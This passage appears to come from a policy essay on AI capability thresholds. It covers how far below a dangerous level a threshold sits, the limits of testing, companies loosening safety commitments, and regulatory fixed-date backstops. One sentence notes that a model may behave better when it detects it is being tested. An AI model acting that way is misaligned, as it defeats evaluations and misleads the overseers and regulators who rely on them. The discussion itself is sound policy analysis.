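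threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(12 months ÷ 4 months) = dangerous level ÷ 8

The threshold would therefore have to be an eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every two months, the threshold would have to be one sixty-fourth of that level. The developer could set a higher threshold if it paused development until the safeguard was ready, but pausing would be expensive, and a rival might not wait.

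Tests can also be wrong. Testers may underestimate a model's abilities if they give it poor instructions or too few tools, and another user may get much more out of it a month later. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Outside testers, repeated tests after release and a safety margin all help, but none guarantees a correct result.

Another objection is that companies can move thresholds that become inconvenient. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protections. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to hold back models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. A threshold can change for good reasons, such as a better test. The semiconductor roadmap also changed its figures every two years, but it published each edition, so readers could see what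 had changed. The American testing framework's threshold is secret, so nobody outside the framework can see whether it changes.

A fixed date can serve as a backstop in case a test fails or comes too late. The European Commission similarly proposed in November 2025 that the high-risk rules start some months after the technical standards were ready, or on a final date if that came first. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates alone, which made planning easier for companies. For the most capable models, a government could require a safeguard as soon as a model passed a published threshold, or by the end of 2027 at the latest.
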